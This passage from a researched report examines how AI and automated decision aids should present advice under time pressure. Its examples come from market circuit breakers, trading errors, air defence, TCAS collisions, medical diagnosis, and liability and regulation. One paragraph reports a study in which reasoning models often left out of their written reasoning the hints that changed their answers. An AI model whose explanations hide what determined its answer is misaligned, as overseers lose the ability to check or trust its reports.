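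4. If the best offer to sell drops to the bottom of the band, or the best bid rises to the top, and stays there for 15 seconds, the stock's main exchange declares a five-minute pause that applies everywhere.

### Five seconds in Chicago

The best-known pause was far shorter and came during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the joint report by staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

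At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts on the S&P 500 that trade in Chicago. The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, so it sold faster when others traded faster. The E-mini fell 5.1 percent in 13 minutes. By then buyers were offering to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day.

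Terrence Duffy, executive chairman of CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, described the last second of the fall in his testimony to the US Senate (*Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, 2010). Many traders had left stop orders, instructions to sell automatically if the price drops to a certain level. A stop order for 150 contracts at 1062 pushed the price down far enough to trigger others, which triggered another for 150 contracts at 1059. More were waiting below 1056. The exchange's software pauses trading when a chain of stop orders would move the E-mini by more than about six points, and it did so here.

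| New York time | E-mini price |
|---|---|
| 2:45:27 | Just under 1070 |
| 2:45:28, the pause begins | 1056 |
| 2:45:33, trading resumes | 1056.75 |
| Within the next three minutes | 1097 |

A person can barely read a screen in five seconds, let alone find out why a market is falling. The pause probably helped mainly by interrupting the chain of automatic sales and giving buyers' orders, many of them from other programs, time to arrive.

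Duffy credited the pause with helping the recovery, but his company had designed it. An S&P 500 fund that traded on the stock exchanges had no such pause, yet it turned upwards at almost the same moment. That could mean the fall was ending anyway, or that the fund followed the E-mini, since many traders make their living by keeping the two prices in line. Kirilenko and colleagues were convinced enough to recommend more short pauses, each followed by a coordinated reopening. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might be too short after a big news event.

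Individual stocks kept falling after the E-mini recovered. The New York Stock Exchange switched Procter & Gamble and the consulting firm Accenture to a slower form of trading within 45 seconds of the Chicago pause, but other exchanges did not slow down. Shares in Accenture, a large and healthy company, sold for one cent at 2:47:54. Duffy thought orders had moved to those other exchanges, which had fewer buyers. His third example, the manufacturer 3M, doesn't fit this explanation, because its shares hit their lowest price almost five minutes before New York slowed trading in them.

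The market-wide circuit breaker in force at the time did not trigger. It was based on the Dow Jones index, which fell by just under 10 percent at an hour when only a 20 percent fall would have caused a halt. In 2012 all the US stock exchanges adopted new, uniform rules for market-wide halts on a trial basis (Federal Register, 2020).

### Can a halt speed up the fall it is meant to stop?

A trader who expects a trading halt may rush to sell while it is still possible. If many traders do this, their selling pushes prices towards the level that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994. In a later model by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, investors who have borrowed to buy shares cut their holdings before a halt because they cannot adjust them during it. This makes prices more volatile near the trigger and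 a halt more likely.

In China, from 4 January 2016, a 5 percent fall in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both triggers on the first day. On 7 January it reached the first within 15 minutes of opening, and the second within about two minutes of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the scheme that evening, after four trading days, and named the magnet effect as one of its problems.

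The two triggers were only two percentage points apart, and Chinese shares had often moved that much in a day during the turmoil of 2015, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry. But some of those falls would probably have happened anyway. On 26 January, when the circuit breaker was no longer in place, the index fell about 6 percent.

The American triggers are further apart, and the first one stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread:

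| Date | S&P 500 down 7 percent at | Fall by the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

On three of these days the market closed lower than it had been at the halt, so the pause did not end the selling, but the index never reached the second trigger. It came close on 16 March. A working group from the exchanges and the financial industry concluded that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm. The SEC made the scheme permanent two years later, in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022).

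These halts are a poor test of the magnet effect. Three came within minutes of the opening, so traders had hardly any time to watch prices approach the trigger. Only the 18 March halt followed hours of ordinary trading. Nobody can know how far prices would have fallen on any of the four days if trading had not been halted.

Markets have also come near a limit without falling through it. During the sell-off over American tariffs in April 2025, the S&P 500 closed down 6 percent one day without reaching the 7 percent limit. Futures have their own 7 percent limit overnight, and NBC Miami reported that futures on the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, briefly touched it and then rebounded.

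The evidence suggests that the spacing of the triggers matters a great deal. A halt with plenty of room before the next one seems to do little harm and may do some good, while China's closely spaced triggers probably made things worse. The Chicago pause avoids much of this problem because it responds to a chain of stop orders rather than to a published price level, which gives traders less of a target to race towards. It also lasts only five seconds, so traders have little reason to fear being locked out.

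### Warnings that nobody had to obey

Trading firms also need to stop their own mistakes before they reach an exchange. Two firms had plenty of warnings but too few controls that could stop an order automatically.

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how, in July 2012, a technician copied new software to only seven of the eight servers that sent out its orders. The eighth still held an old program that nobody had used for years and that no longer recognised when an order was complete.

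From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old program by name. Nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they came in. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders repeatedly. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of the error.

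Senior staff saw the positions growing from the start. Their monitoring screen was a poor evidence display. It showed what the firm held but not the limits, which the person watching had to remember, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account in which the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders.

Knight also had no procedure for shutting the system down. Its technicians looked for the fault while the servers kept trading, although disconnecting everything first would not have required a diagnosis. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which started the old program on those too.

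Citigroup's London office had controls that could stop an order, but they applied to each stock separately. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority explains that the trader entered 58 million as the number of units instead of their value. A data feed had failed, so the field the trader used to check the total multiplied the units by minus one and showed 58 million, the figure the trader expected.

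A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which nobody could override. Most were soft blocks, and the trader dismissed them all with one click. The warning that should have shown the size of the whole order showed only that market data were missing. A second pop-up showed the total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

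| Stage | Value of the order |
|---|---|
| What the trader intended | $58 million |
| What the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Left after the hard blocks | $196 billion |
| Accepted by the trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Left after the algorithm's own controls | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

The algorithm spread its sales over the day, which gave the trader time to notice a strange figure on another screen and cancel the order after 14 minutes. By then an index of European shares had fallen by just over 4 percent. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the FCA fined it £27.8 million. A second regulator, the PRA, fined it another £33.9 million, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024).

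The monitoring staff did no better than the trader. The usual team was on leave, and its stand-in did not pass on 284 alerts about the orders. As the market fell, the stand-in team phoned other desks and read the news to find out why. Another team raised the problem by email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

A hard block on total value would have stopped the entire order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, with a limit of $4 billion by 2022, and London added the same limit eleven days after the accident. Under the threshold formula, the choice should have been easy. If holding up a genuine order for a check costs $10,000 (an invented figure) and letting a mistaken one through costs $48 million, a block is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above about 1 in 4,800. The chance is well above that for an order thousands of times larger than the desk intended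 to place.

The second pop-up showed the correct total, and the trader still approved it, which suggests that clearer evidence may not have been enough. Having just dismissed hundreds of warnings probably made the trader more likely to dismiss this one.

### Where else a pause could work

A market-wide halt needs someone who can impose it on everybody. Otherwise trading moves elsewhere, as it probably did with Accenture's shares. Waiting also has to do little damage. Fifteen minutes without trading can hurt an investor who needs cash urgently, but the companies behind the shares carry on as before. Finally, nobody should be able to use the pause to do harm, and a halt limits this by stopping all the competing traders at once.

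Air defence fails all of these tests if the threat is real. A commander can order a crew to hold fire, but the missile keeps coming. An enemy who knew that crews always waited thirty seconds could plan an attack around the delay. If the aircraft is friendly, though, waiting does no harm and may save it, as it probably would have saved the Tornado in 2003.

A short wait can still make sense when there is time to spare. A crew with four minutes and an interceptor that reaches its target in seconds can use the first two minutes to call the pilot, though it gives up some of its chance of a second shot. Commanders can also halt their own side's fire when they suspect a mistake, as the strike group's watch officer belatedly did in the Gettysburg accident.

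In **medicine**, no opponent can exploit a doctor's hesitation, so the risk of pausing depends on how quickly the patient is getting worse. Surgical teams routinely stop for about a minute before the first cut to confirm that they have the right patient and the right operation. Even in a cardiac arrest, the few seconds that the Paris defibrillators took for a confirmation were worthwhile. Hospitals can also use the kind of block that Citigroup lacked. Many drug pumps have soft limits, which a nurse can override, and hard limits, which block the dose entirely. A hard limit suits a dose that no patient should ever receive, but it could be dangerous if it blocked an unusual dose that a patient urgently needed.

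When a nuclear warning comes, no authority can halt both sides, and an attacker would gain from any delay that let its missiles destroy the other side's before launch. Leaders who expect to lose their land-based missiles have a reason to launch early, much as traders who expect the market to close have a reason to trade early. A country with submarines safely at sea can wait at less risk than one that relies on missiles in known silos. If the alarm is false, as in November 1979 and June 1980, waiting gives officers time to find the fault.

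## Delaying, limiting or withholding the recommendation

When nobody can halt events, a designer can still control the machine's advice. The machine might delay its recommendation, give one only in some cases, or show something else that leaves more of the choice to the officer.

### Advice after a first judgement

In this design the officer studies the evidence and enters her own answer before she sees the machine's. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) also describes milder versions, in which the advice appears on request or after a 30-second wait. Such delays make people less likely to accept wrong advice, but experts may also ignore good advice. The paper cites studies in which radiologists made less use of an AI's advice when they judged the X-ray first, even though the AI was more accurate.

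Delaying the recommendation uses up scarce time in a short engagement. In the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, rushed people took longer when they answered before seeing the AI's recommendation. A 30-second wait would use up almost half of the 68 seconds the ship's crew had.

The software should also not receive the officer's first answer, because an AI that has her answer can't give her an independent second opinion. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) report that clinician input steers AI toward accurate recommendations and harmful ones.

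### Evidence for and against each option

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, compared most decision aids to a friend who always announces an answer and then defends it. He proposed "evaluative AI", which he likened to a friend who asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it. In his example, software for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possible diagnoses to three, and the doctor chooses one to examine. If the doctor chooses a common skin cancer, the software might list the lesion's colour and bleeding as evidence for that diagnosis and its irregular shape and itchiness as evidence against it.

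Le and colleagues built a numerical version. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence x, they calculate:

weight of evidence = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

This is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio from the threshold calculation, so a user can add the values for each piece of evidence instead of multiplying them. The user has to supply the base rate. The sum is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent, and an aircraft's height and speed, for example, often aren't.

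In the main experiment, 302 members of the public judged whether 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The AI was wrong about half of the houses.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right | Average session |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer and the evidence for it | 74% | 18% | 17.9 minutes |
| The same evidence without the answer | 54% | 41% | 18.6 minutes |
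| Evidence on all three prices | 53% | 24% | 18.1 minutes |

People's confidence also matched their accuracy better when they saw evidence on all three prices. But when an AI is wrong half the time, any design that makes people less likely to follow it has an advantage. Compared with the recommendation, evidence on all the options led people to follow about 21 fewer of every 100 wrong answers, but also about 7 fewer of every 100 right ones. If those rates held for other AIs, and everyone who stopped following a wrong answer found the right one, the evidence display would lead to more correct decisions than the recommendation only if the AI was right less than about 76 percent of the time.

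A second test used an AI close to that level. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people to estimate how likely it was that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. The AI was right about 15 of the 20 strangers in the pool. Accuracy did not differ significantly among people who could open evidence for and against, people who saw only a recommendation and people who had no help. Those who could open evidence took 52 seconds per stranger, compared with 41 for those who saw only a recommendation. Only 63 percent of the people who could open evidence did so every time.

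Miller limited evaluative AI to infrequent decisions that leave time to explore the options. This excludes the shortest air-defence engagements, but not one with a drone that takes most of an hour to arrive.

### Safe limits instead of a path

A machine can also show which actions are safe without choosing among them. *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight* (Friesen, Borst and colleagues, 2022) tested this with eight pilots in a simulator. Software checked thousands of possible turning points between the helicopter and its target, and recorded whether the route through each one entered bad weather and how much distance it added. One display used the results to suggest a single route, another showed the range of possible routes, and a third was a plain map.

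The software considered only routes with at most one turn, so in some situations the pilots had to find the best route themselves. They did so in only 6 of 16 cases with the suggested route, compared with 14 of 16 with the range of routes and 14 of 16 with the plain map. Yet the pilots preferred the suggestion, particularly in these situations.

For an air defence crew, the most useful limit might be the last moment at which an interceptor could still reach the target. A clock counting down to that moment would show the officer how long she can keep checking. The countdown would be unreliable if the software misidentified what was approaching, and a nervous crew might treat zero as an instruction to fire.

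### Advice only when confident, or only against acting

A selective system recommends an action only when its confidence is high and otherwise shows the evidence alone. Kornowicz cites a 2023 experiment by Ma and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong advice if they saw recommendations only when the AI was more likely to be right.

In an invented example, an AI is confident in half of all cases and right in 95 percent of those, but right in only 65 percent of the rest. A crew that always follows it will be right 80 percent of the time. If the AI withholds its recommendation in the uncertain half and the crew gets 75 percent of those cases right alone, overall accuracy rises to 85 percent. If the crew gets only 55 percent of them right, overall accuracy falls to 75 percent. The confidence level below which the AI withholds its recommendation should therefore depend on how well the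 crew does without help. This approach also relies on the AI's confidence being lower when it is likely to be wrong, but in October 1979 a radar reported a falling piece of rocket as a missile launch with high confidence.

Selective advice disappears when the case is difficult, and people may not be ready to decide without it. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues gave about 300 chess players help at critical moments. Showing players the best move helped most immediately, but they then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. When the computer only warned them that a moment was critical, the immediate benefit was smaller, but they played better afterwards. Expert players got more than 70 percent of the benefit of being shown the best move from the warning alone.

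One-sided advice, in which the software may recommend holding fire but never firing, is meant for decisions where acting wrongly would be far worse than failing to act. It adds no delay, and an officer who has mistaken a climbing airliner for a threat gets a direct recommendation to hold fire.

But silence then becomes a signal too. Suppose the software advises holding fire for 90 percent of harmless aircraft and, by mistake, for 10 percent of hostile ones. It is then nine times as likely to stay silent about a hostile aircraft as about a harmless one. Near the battle, where 1 unidentified aircraft in 20 was hostile, silence alone raises the chance that an aircraft is hostile to 32 percent, above the crew's threshold of 25 percent. In the quiet sector, it raises the chance to only about 4 percent. An enemy who learned what triggers the advice could also imitate those triggers. The case for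 this design rests more on arithmetic than on experiments.

### TCAS: evidence first, then an order

Large airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which starts as an evidence display and ends as a directive:

1. TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second and estimates how soon each could come dangerously close.
2. Between 20 and 48 seconds before the closest approach, depending on height, a recorded voice announces "traffic". Pilots look for the other aircraft and prepare, but should not manoeuvre on this warning alone.
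3. Between 15 and 35 seconds before, TCAS orders a climb or a descent. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems exchange messages so that one crew climbs while the other descends. Pilots have about five seconds to respond.
4. Once the aircraft are moving apart, the voice announces that the conflict is over.

An aircraft climbing at the usual 1,500 feet a minute gains 750 feet in thirty seconds. If the other aircraft descends at the same rate, they pass up to 1,500 feet apart.

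An order suits this problem because each pilot's escape depends on what the other does. Two careful pilots who judge the evidence for themselves may both decide to descend. A needless climb also does very little harm, so the threshold for giving the order can be low. The wording still matters, because some pilots who heard "adjust vertical speed, adjust" sped up their climb or descent when they should have slowed it. Designers therefore changed the words to "level off".

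TCAS gives no orders close to the ground, because a descent could end in a crash. On 29 January 2025, the crew of a regional jet landing at Washington heard the warning "traffic" about 20 seconds before they collided with an Army helicopter at roughly 300 feet. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. An order might not have saved them either.

### Überlingen and the rule on whom to obey

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner carrying mostly schoolchildren and a DHL cargo jet were flying towards the same point at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The only controller on duty at his Zurich centre was working at two desks, and maintenance had disabled the visual warning that would have shown him the conflict. German accident investigators reconstructed the last 50 seconds:

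| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic in both cockpits |
| 43 | The controller tells the Russian crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS orders the DHL crew to descend faster |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Russian crew to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide just below 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people aboard |

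The Russian co-pilot pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb, and the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. Neither the controller nor TCAS had information about the other's instruction. The crew had received the controller's instruction seven seconds earlier and had already begun to follow it. In the experiments, too, people short of time stuck with whatever came first.

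The investigators blamed the controller's late reaction and the Russian crew's descent against the TCAS order, but also found the rules incomplete and partly contradictory. The Russian airliner's manual described obeying controllers as the most important protection against a collision and TCAS as a supplement. Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided after one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS.

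In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS order even if a controller contradicts it, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre against the order. Once a pilot reports a TCAS order, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path. Engineers also improved the software's ability to reverse the orders to both aircraft if one crew is not following its order.

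A directive is safe only if everyone knows which source has priority. If a Patriot crew received a firing order from its battalion and an instruction to hold from an AI, it would need a rule, settled before the shift, about which to follow.

### The case for withholding

One argument for withholding recommendations is that users should set their own threshold for acting, and a recommendation is based on someone else's. But commanders can choose a threshold in advance, with more care than an officer who has a minute left, and people adjust their own thresholds too little when conditions change. Regulators set the threshold for TCAS because a needless climb does about the same harm on every flight. The argument is much stronger for air defence, where the consequences of shooting down the wrong aircraft may change overnight if a war begins. Showing the threshold beside the recommendation would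 at least let a commander correct it.

People also anchor on advice, starting from it and adjusting too little. The helicopter pilots did this, as did the people who saw the AI's house prices. But evidence can also mislead people. In Le and colleagues' follow-up experiment, the evidence for one house strongly favoured a medium price when the true price was high, and everyone who saw evidence on all three prices chose medium. Withholding the recommendation reduces anchoring on a wrong conclusion, but it does little to protect people when the evidence behind it is wrong.

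One argument for withholding a recommendation is that an AI may not know what a person knows. No radar software could have read the letter announcing the Norwegian rocket. But people lack context too. The Überlingen controller told the Russian crew that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left. Missing context is a reason to withhold advice only if the officer has the missing information and enough time to use it. Otherwise, it would be better for the AI to give its advice and list what it could not check, such as flight plans or whether a transponder was faulty.

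### The case for recommending

People under pressure often can't combine the evidence, while a machine can do it instantly. Rushed participants in the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues did much better with advice than alone. Poulidis and colleagues, who saw the benefits of merely drawing attention to a decision, still favour naming the action when there is no time to think, as in a mid-air collision. But a machine can combine the evidence without recommending an action. It can report a 70 percent chance that an aircraft is hostile, for example, which leaves the officer only to compare that number with her threshold for acting.

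Another argument is that withholding advice doesn't make a machine neutral, because somebody has to select the evidence. Miller's skin-lesion screen plays down four of the seven diagnoses before the doctor has considered any of them. Evidence can also discourage checking. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a study of AI answers with citations in dermatology, warns that a displayed source can replace the checking it should prompt.

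In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 208 people had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to accept an AI's verdict or do more research. They rated the underlying documents as the most useful information, but used them less when the AI also gave a written explanation. Even so, some kinds of AI output steer people less than others. On the crisis line, a flag influenced people much less than a recommendation did.

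### Did the evidence produce the answer?

An evidence display is most useful if the machine's conclusion rests on the evidence shown. This is true of the model that Le and colleagues used, which adds up the displayed weights to reach its answer. It is not guaranteed with a language model, because an explanation written to justify a verdict can be sensible without describing how the model reached it. Warren and colleagues produced some of their explanations this way, instructing a language model to explain a verdict using the documents and then lightly editing the result. For others, they first identified the passages that affected the model's certainty and then had the model describe them, which ties the text more closely to the calculation.

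In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions and examined the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25 percent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones, but the experiment shows that a fluent account of the evidence can leave out what determined the answer.

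An officer who agrees with such an explanation may therefore have checked evidence the model did not rely on. Designers can test for this by removing a displayed reading from the input and running the model again. If the conclusion barely changes, the model did not depend on that reading alone. Crews can also check the conclusion directly against the sensors, as officers did in November 1979.

### When silence becomes expensive

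The more accurate an AI becomes, the more people lose when it keeps its conclusion to itself. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case step by step. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes how software organises a simulated panel of experts, which decides what to ask and which tests to order, and revises its ideas as results arrive. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the scores:

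| Simulated cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Typical emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |
| 304 complex published cases | 83% | 36% with reference works, 22% without |

In every 100 such emergency cases, the AI would correctly diagnose at least 33 that the physicians got wrong. Hiding its answer would be hard to justify if doctors would otherwise have used it. Part of the system's advantage comes from how it gathers evidence. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier version, whose step-by-step method raised the accuracy of ordinary AI models by an average of 11 percentage points.

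But a diagnosis names a disease, not a treatment, so a hospital could display the machine's diagnosis with a probability and leave the treatment to the doctor. The Microsoft results are therefore a strong argument against hiding the machine's conclusion, but a weaker one for letting it recommend what to do. The physicians also worked alone rather than in specialist teams, and the study did not measure what happened to patients or how people decide when they have only seconds.

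An AI model also outperformed doctors on real emergency department cases, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). David Reich, a New York hospital executive who was not involved in the test, thought such a model might be ready for use but that nobody yet knew how to introduce it in a way that improves care. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital that will compare MAI-DxO's assessments of patients with physicians' independent ones. That would test the system's accuracy outside a simulation, but not whether seeing its answers improves doctors' decisions. To test that, the hospital would have to show the answers to some doctors and withhold them from others.

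## Who answers for the decision

The design of a machine advisor also affects what an investigator can learn after a wrong decision. Suppose the officer at the radar console fires on an airliner. In one version of the accident, the software recommended firing and she pressed "accept" nine seconds later. In another, an evidence display showed that the aircraft was climbing and had a 30 percent chance of being hostile, and she fired anyway.

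In the first case, an investigator can rerun the software on the same radar data, see which readings produced the advice, and ask who chose the threshold. The log records the nine seconds but not what she did during them. She may have accepted the advice without looking, or already been watching the aircraft for three minutes.

In the second case, the log proves that the machine was right, which makes the officer look careless, but it doesn't show what she saw. The Vincennes investigators had this kind of record, and it is still unclear why the crew reported a descent.

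| Whose part | She followed wrong advice | She misread a correct display |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Which inputs and threshold produced the advice | That the evidence was on the screen, but not whether the layout invited mistakes |
| Commander | Who approved the threshold, if anyone wrote it down | Little, unless written orders set a threshold for firing |
| Operator | When she accepted, but not whether she checked | What she did, but not what she believed |

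The log is most damaging to an officer who rejects advice that turns out to be right, because it shows that she was given the correct answer and didn't act on it. An investigator may not look much further.

Neither log covers the drills that taught her to trust the machine, or what happened to the last person who refused its advice. An investigator has to learn about those by asking people and checking training records. A full screenshot also helps. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority could fault Citigroup's controls partly because it knew how few of the warnings fit on the trader's screen. Without any record, even the basic facts stay in dispute, as they have for the Patriot battalion whose recorders were not working when it shot down Nathan White.

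### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can end up taking the blame, however little control she had. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver, whereas the human here protects the reputation of the system.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which many people blamed on the operators. A light in the control room led them to think a valve was closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Its autopilot switched off when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised.

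A recommendation can easily create a moral crumple zone, because the officer is formally free to refuse it even if she has only ten seconds and no other source to check. An evidence display can create one too. At Three Mile Island, no machine recommended actions to the operators, but a bad display made them look incompetent.

If Elish's idea predicts punishment, the air defence cases fit it badly. The US military did not discipline Captain Rogers of the Vincennes, who later received a medal for his time in command. The defense secretary dropped a proposed letter of censure for one of his officers. No Patriot crews are publicly known to have been punished. The British board attributed the Tornado's loss to the missile criteria, the training and the missing equipment. The Gettysburg investigators criticised the captain and his team, but also the strike group that had tolerated failing equipment.

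The idea better explains who escapes blame. Fogarty's investigation concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and blamed the Vincennes disaster largely on errors the crew made under stress. Relatives of the passengers sued the US government and the companies that built Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case because American law does not allow such claims over combat, and no court examined the design of the display. The government later paid the families $61.8 million without accepting legal responsibility.

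Commanders may spare crews partly because they don't want the next crew to hesitate over a real missile. That protects operators, but it also means no court has to establish how much they were at fault.

Petrov, the Soviet officer who rejected a false missile warning, comes closer to Elish's pattern, even though he was right. By his own account, he was reprimanded for not keeping the log during the alarm. He believed his superiors could not reward him without punishing the influential people behind the faulty system.

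After the mid-air collision at Überlingen, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company, including managers. The controller, who was the person most directly involved, had already been killed at his home by a man who lost his wife and children in the crash.

### What jurors make of refused advice

Researchers have studied blame more closely in medicine than in the military because patients can sue doctors, while airline passengers cannot sue a warship's crew in the same way. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults a story in which an AI system recommended either standard or unusual care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed.

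Participants judged a doctor less harshly for accepting an AI's advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended unusual care, a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care received no similar leniency. Lawyers had expected standard care to be the safe choice whatever the AI recommended. These results suggest that a doctor worried only about a jury has little reason to reject the AI's advice.

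In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2025), 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

| What the radiologist missed | No AI | AI missed it too | AI found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 56% | 50% | 73% |
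| Cancer | 65% | 64% | 79% |

The radiologist looked clearly worse when the AI had found the problem they missed. If the AI had missed it too, the radiologist did not look significantly better than with no AI. Using the software therefore exposed the radiologist to extra blame without reliably protecting them.

The AI in this experiment was an evidence display by this report's definitions, because it reported a finding without recommending a treatment. Even without a recommendation, having the AI's correct finding on record hurt the radiologist. But people were generally more lenient when they learned the AI's error rates, for example that half of its positive findings were false alarms. Showing an AI's error rates may therefore protect people who have good reason to disagree with it.

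The participants were members of the public reading short stories. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another, which could weaken or strengthen the effect. The studies also don't measure whether doctors change their behaviour.

The threshold formula can illustrate how the risk of blame might change a radiologist's decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that missing a brain bleed is 19 times as bad as ordering a needless second scan. She should then order the scan when the chance of a bleed is above 5 percent. The AI's finding raises the share of people siding with the patient from 56 to 73 percent. If this leads her to treat a miss as 1.3 times as bad as before, her threshold drops to about 3.9 percent. The AI's finding may also rightly make her think a bleed is more likely, but the lower threshold is a separate effect that does nothing for the patient.

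That shift is modest, and a needless scan does limited harm. Fear of liability could have a larger effect, because people may overestimate their legal risk, and some of the trauma clinicians in the earlier experiment already worried about refusing advice. In air defence, the same fear could push a crew towards firing. If an officer refuses a recommendation to fire and a missile kills her comrades, her refusal is in the log, but few people will hear of it if the aircraft lands safely. After enough inquiries into such deaths, crews may treat a recommendation as a directive, even if the manual says they are free to refuse.

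The rules tell pilots to obey TCAS, the collision warning system, so they do not have this problem. Where the rules leave a person free to refuse a recommendation, her superiors could protect her by judging the refusal on what she knew at the time. They could also review some of the accepted recommendations, so that refusals are not the only decisions scrutinized.

### Rules for hospitals and for Europe

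Under a 2016 American law, some software that helps medical professionals make decisions is not a medical device and needs no review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must, among other things, let the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not have to rely mainly on them. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated software as a device if it gave a specific directive or supported time-critical decisions. The agency was worried about automation bias, which it expected to be worse when people are rushed. In January 2026, it said it no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option makes clinical sense and the software meets the other conditions. It still treats software for time-critical decisions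 as a device, because a doctor with no time cannot review the reasoning.

The FDA allows devices to make urgent recommendations. An automated defibrillator, for example, tells its user what to do, and its maker has to satisfy the FDA before selling it. Leaving out the recommendation does not necessarily avoid review, because an urgent alarm that only reports a risk can also count as a medical device. The most important factor is whether the doctor has time to check the output.

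Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act also covers both designs, mentioning systems that provide information as well as those that provide recommendations. It requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems, which include software for emergency triage. They must be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Designers must help them stay aware of automation bias. The article sets no minimum time for a decision, so a triage nurse might have full legal power to overrule the software but only four seconds to do so.

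The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14 therefore covers a European hospital's triage software but not software that advises a European missile battery on firing.

### What the Pentagon requires

The main American policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapon designers to make sure that people can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about using force. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, cite a Congressional Research Service analyst who explains that a person could do this without manual control, by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. On that reading, a commander who switches Patriot to automatic mode in the morning may have exercised the required judgment for a shot in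 the afternoon.

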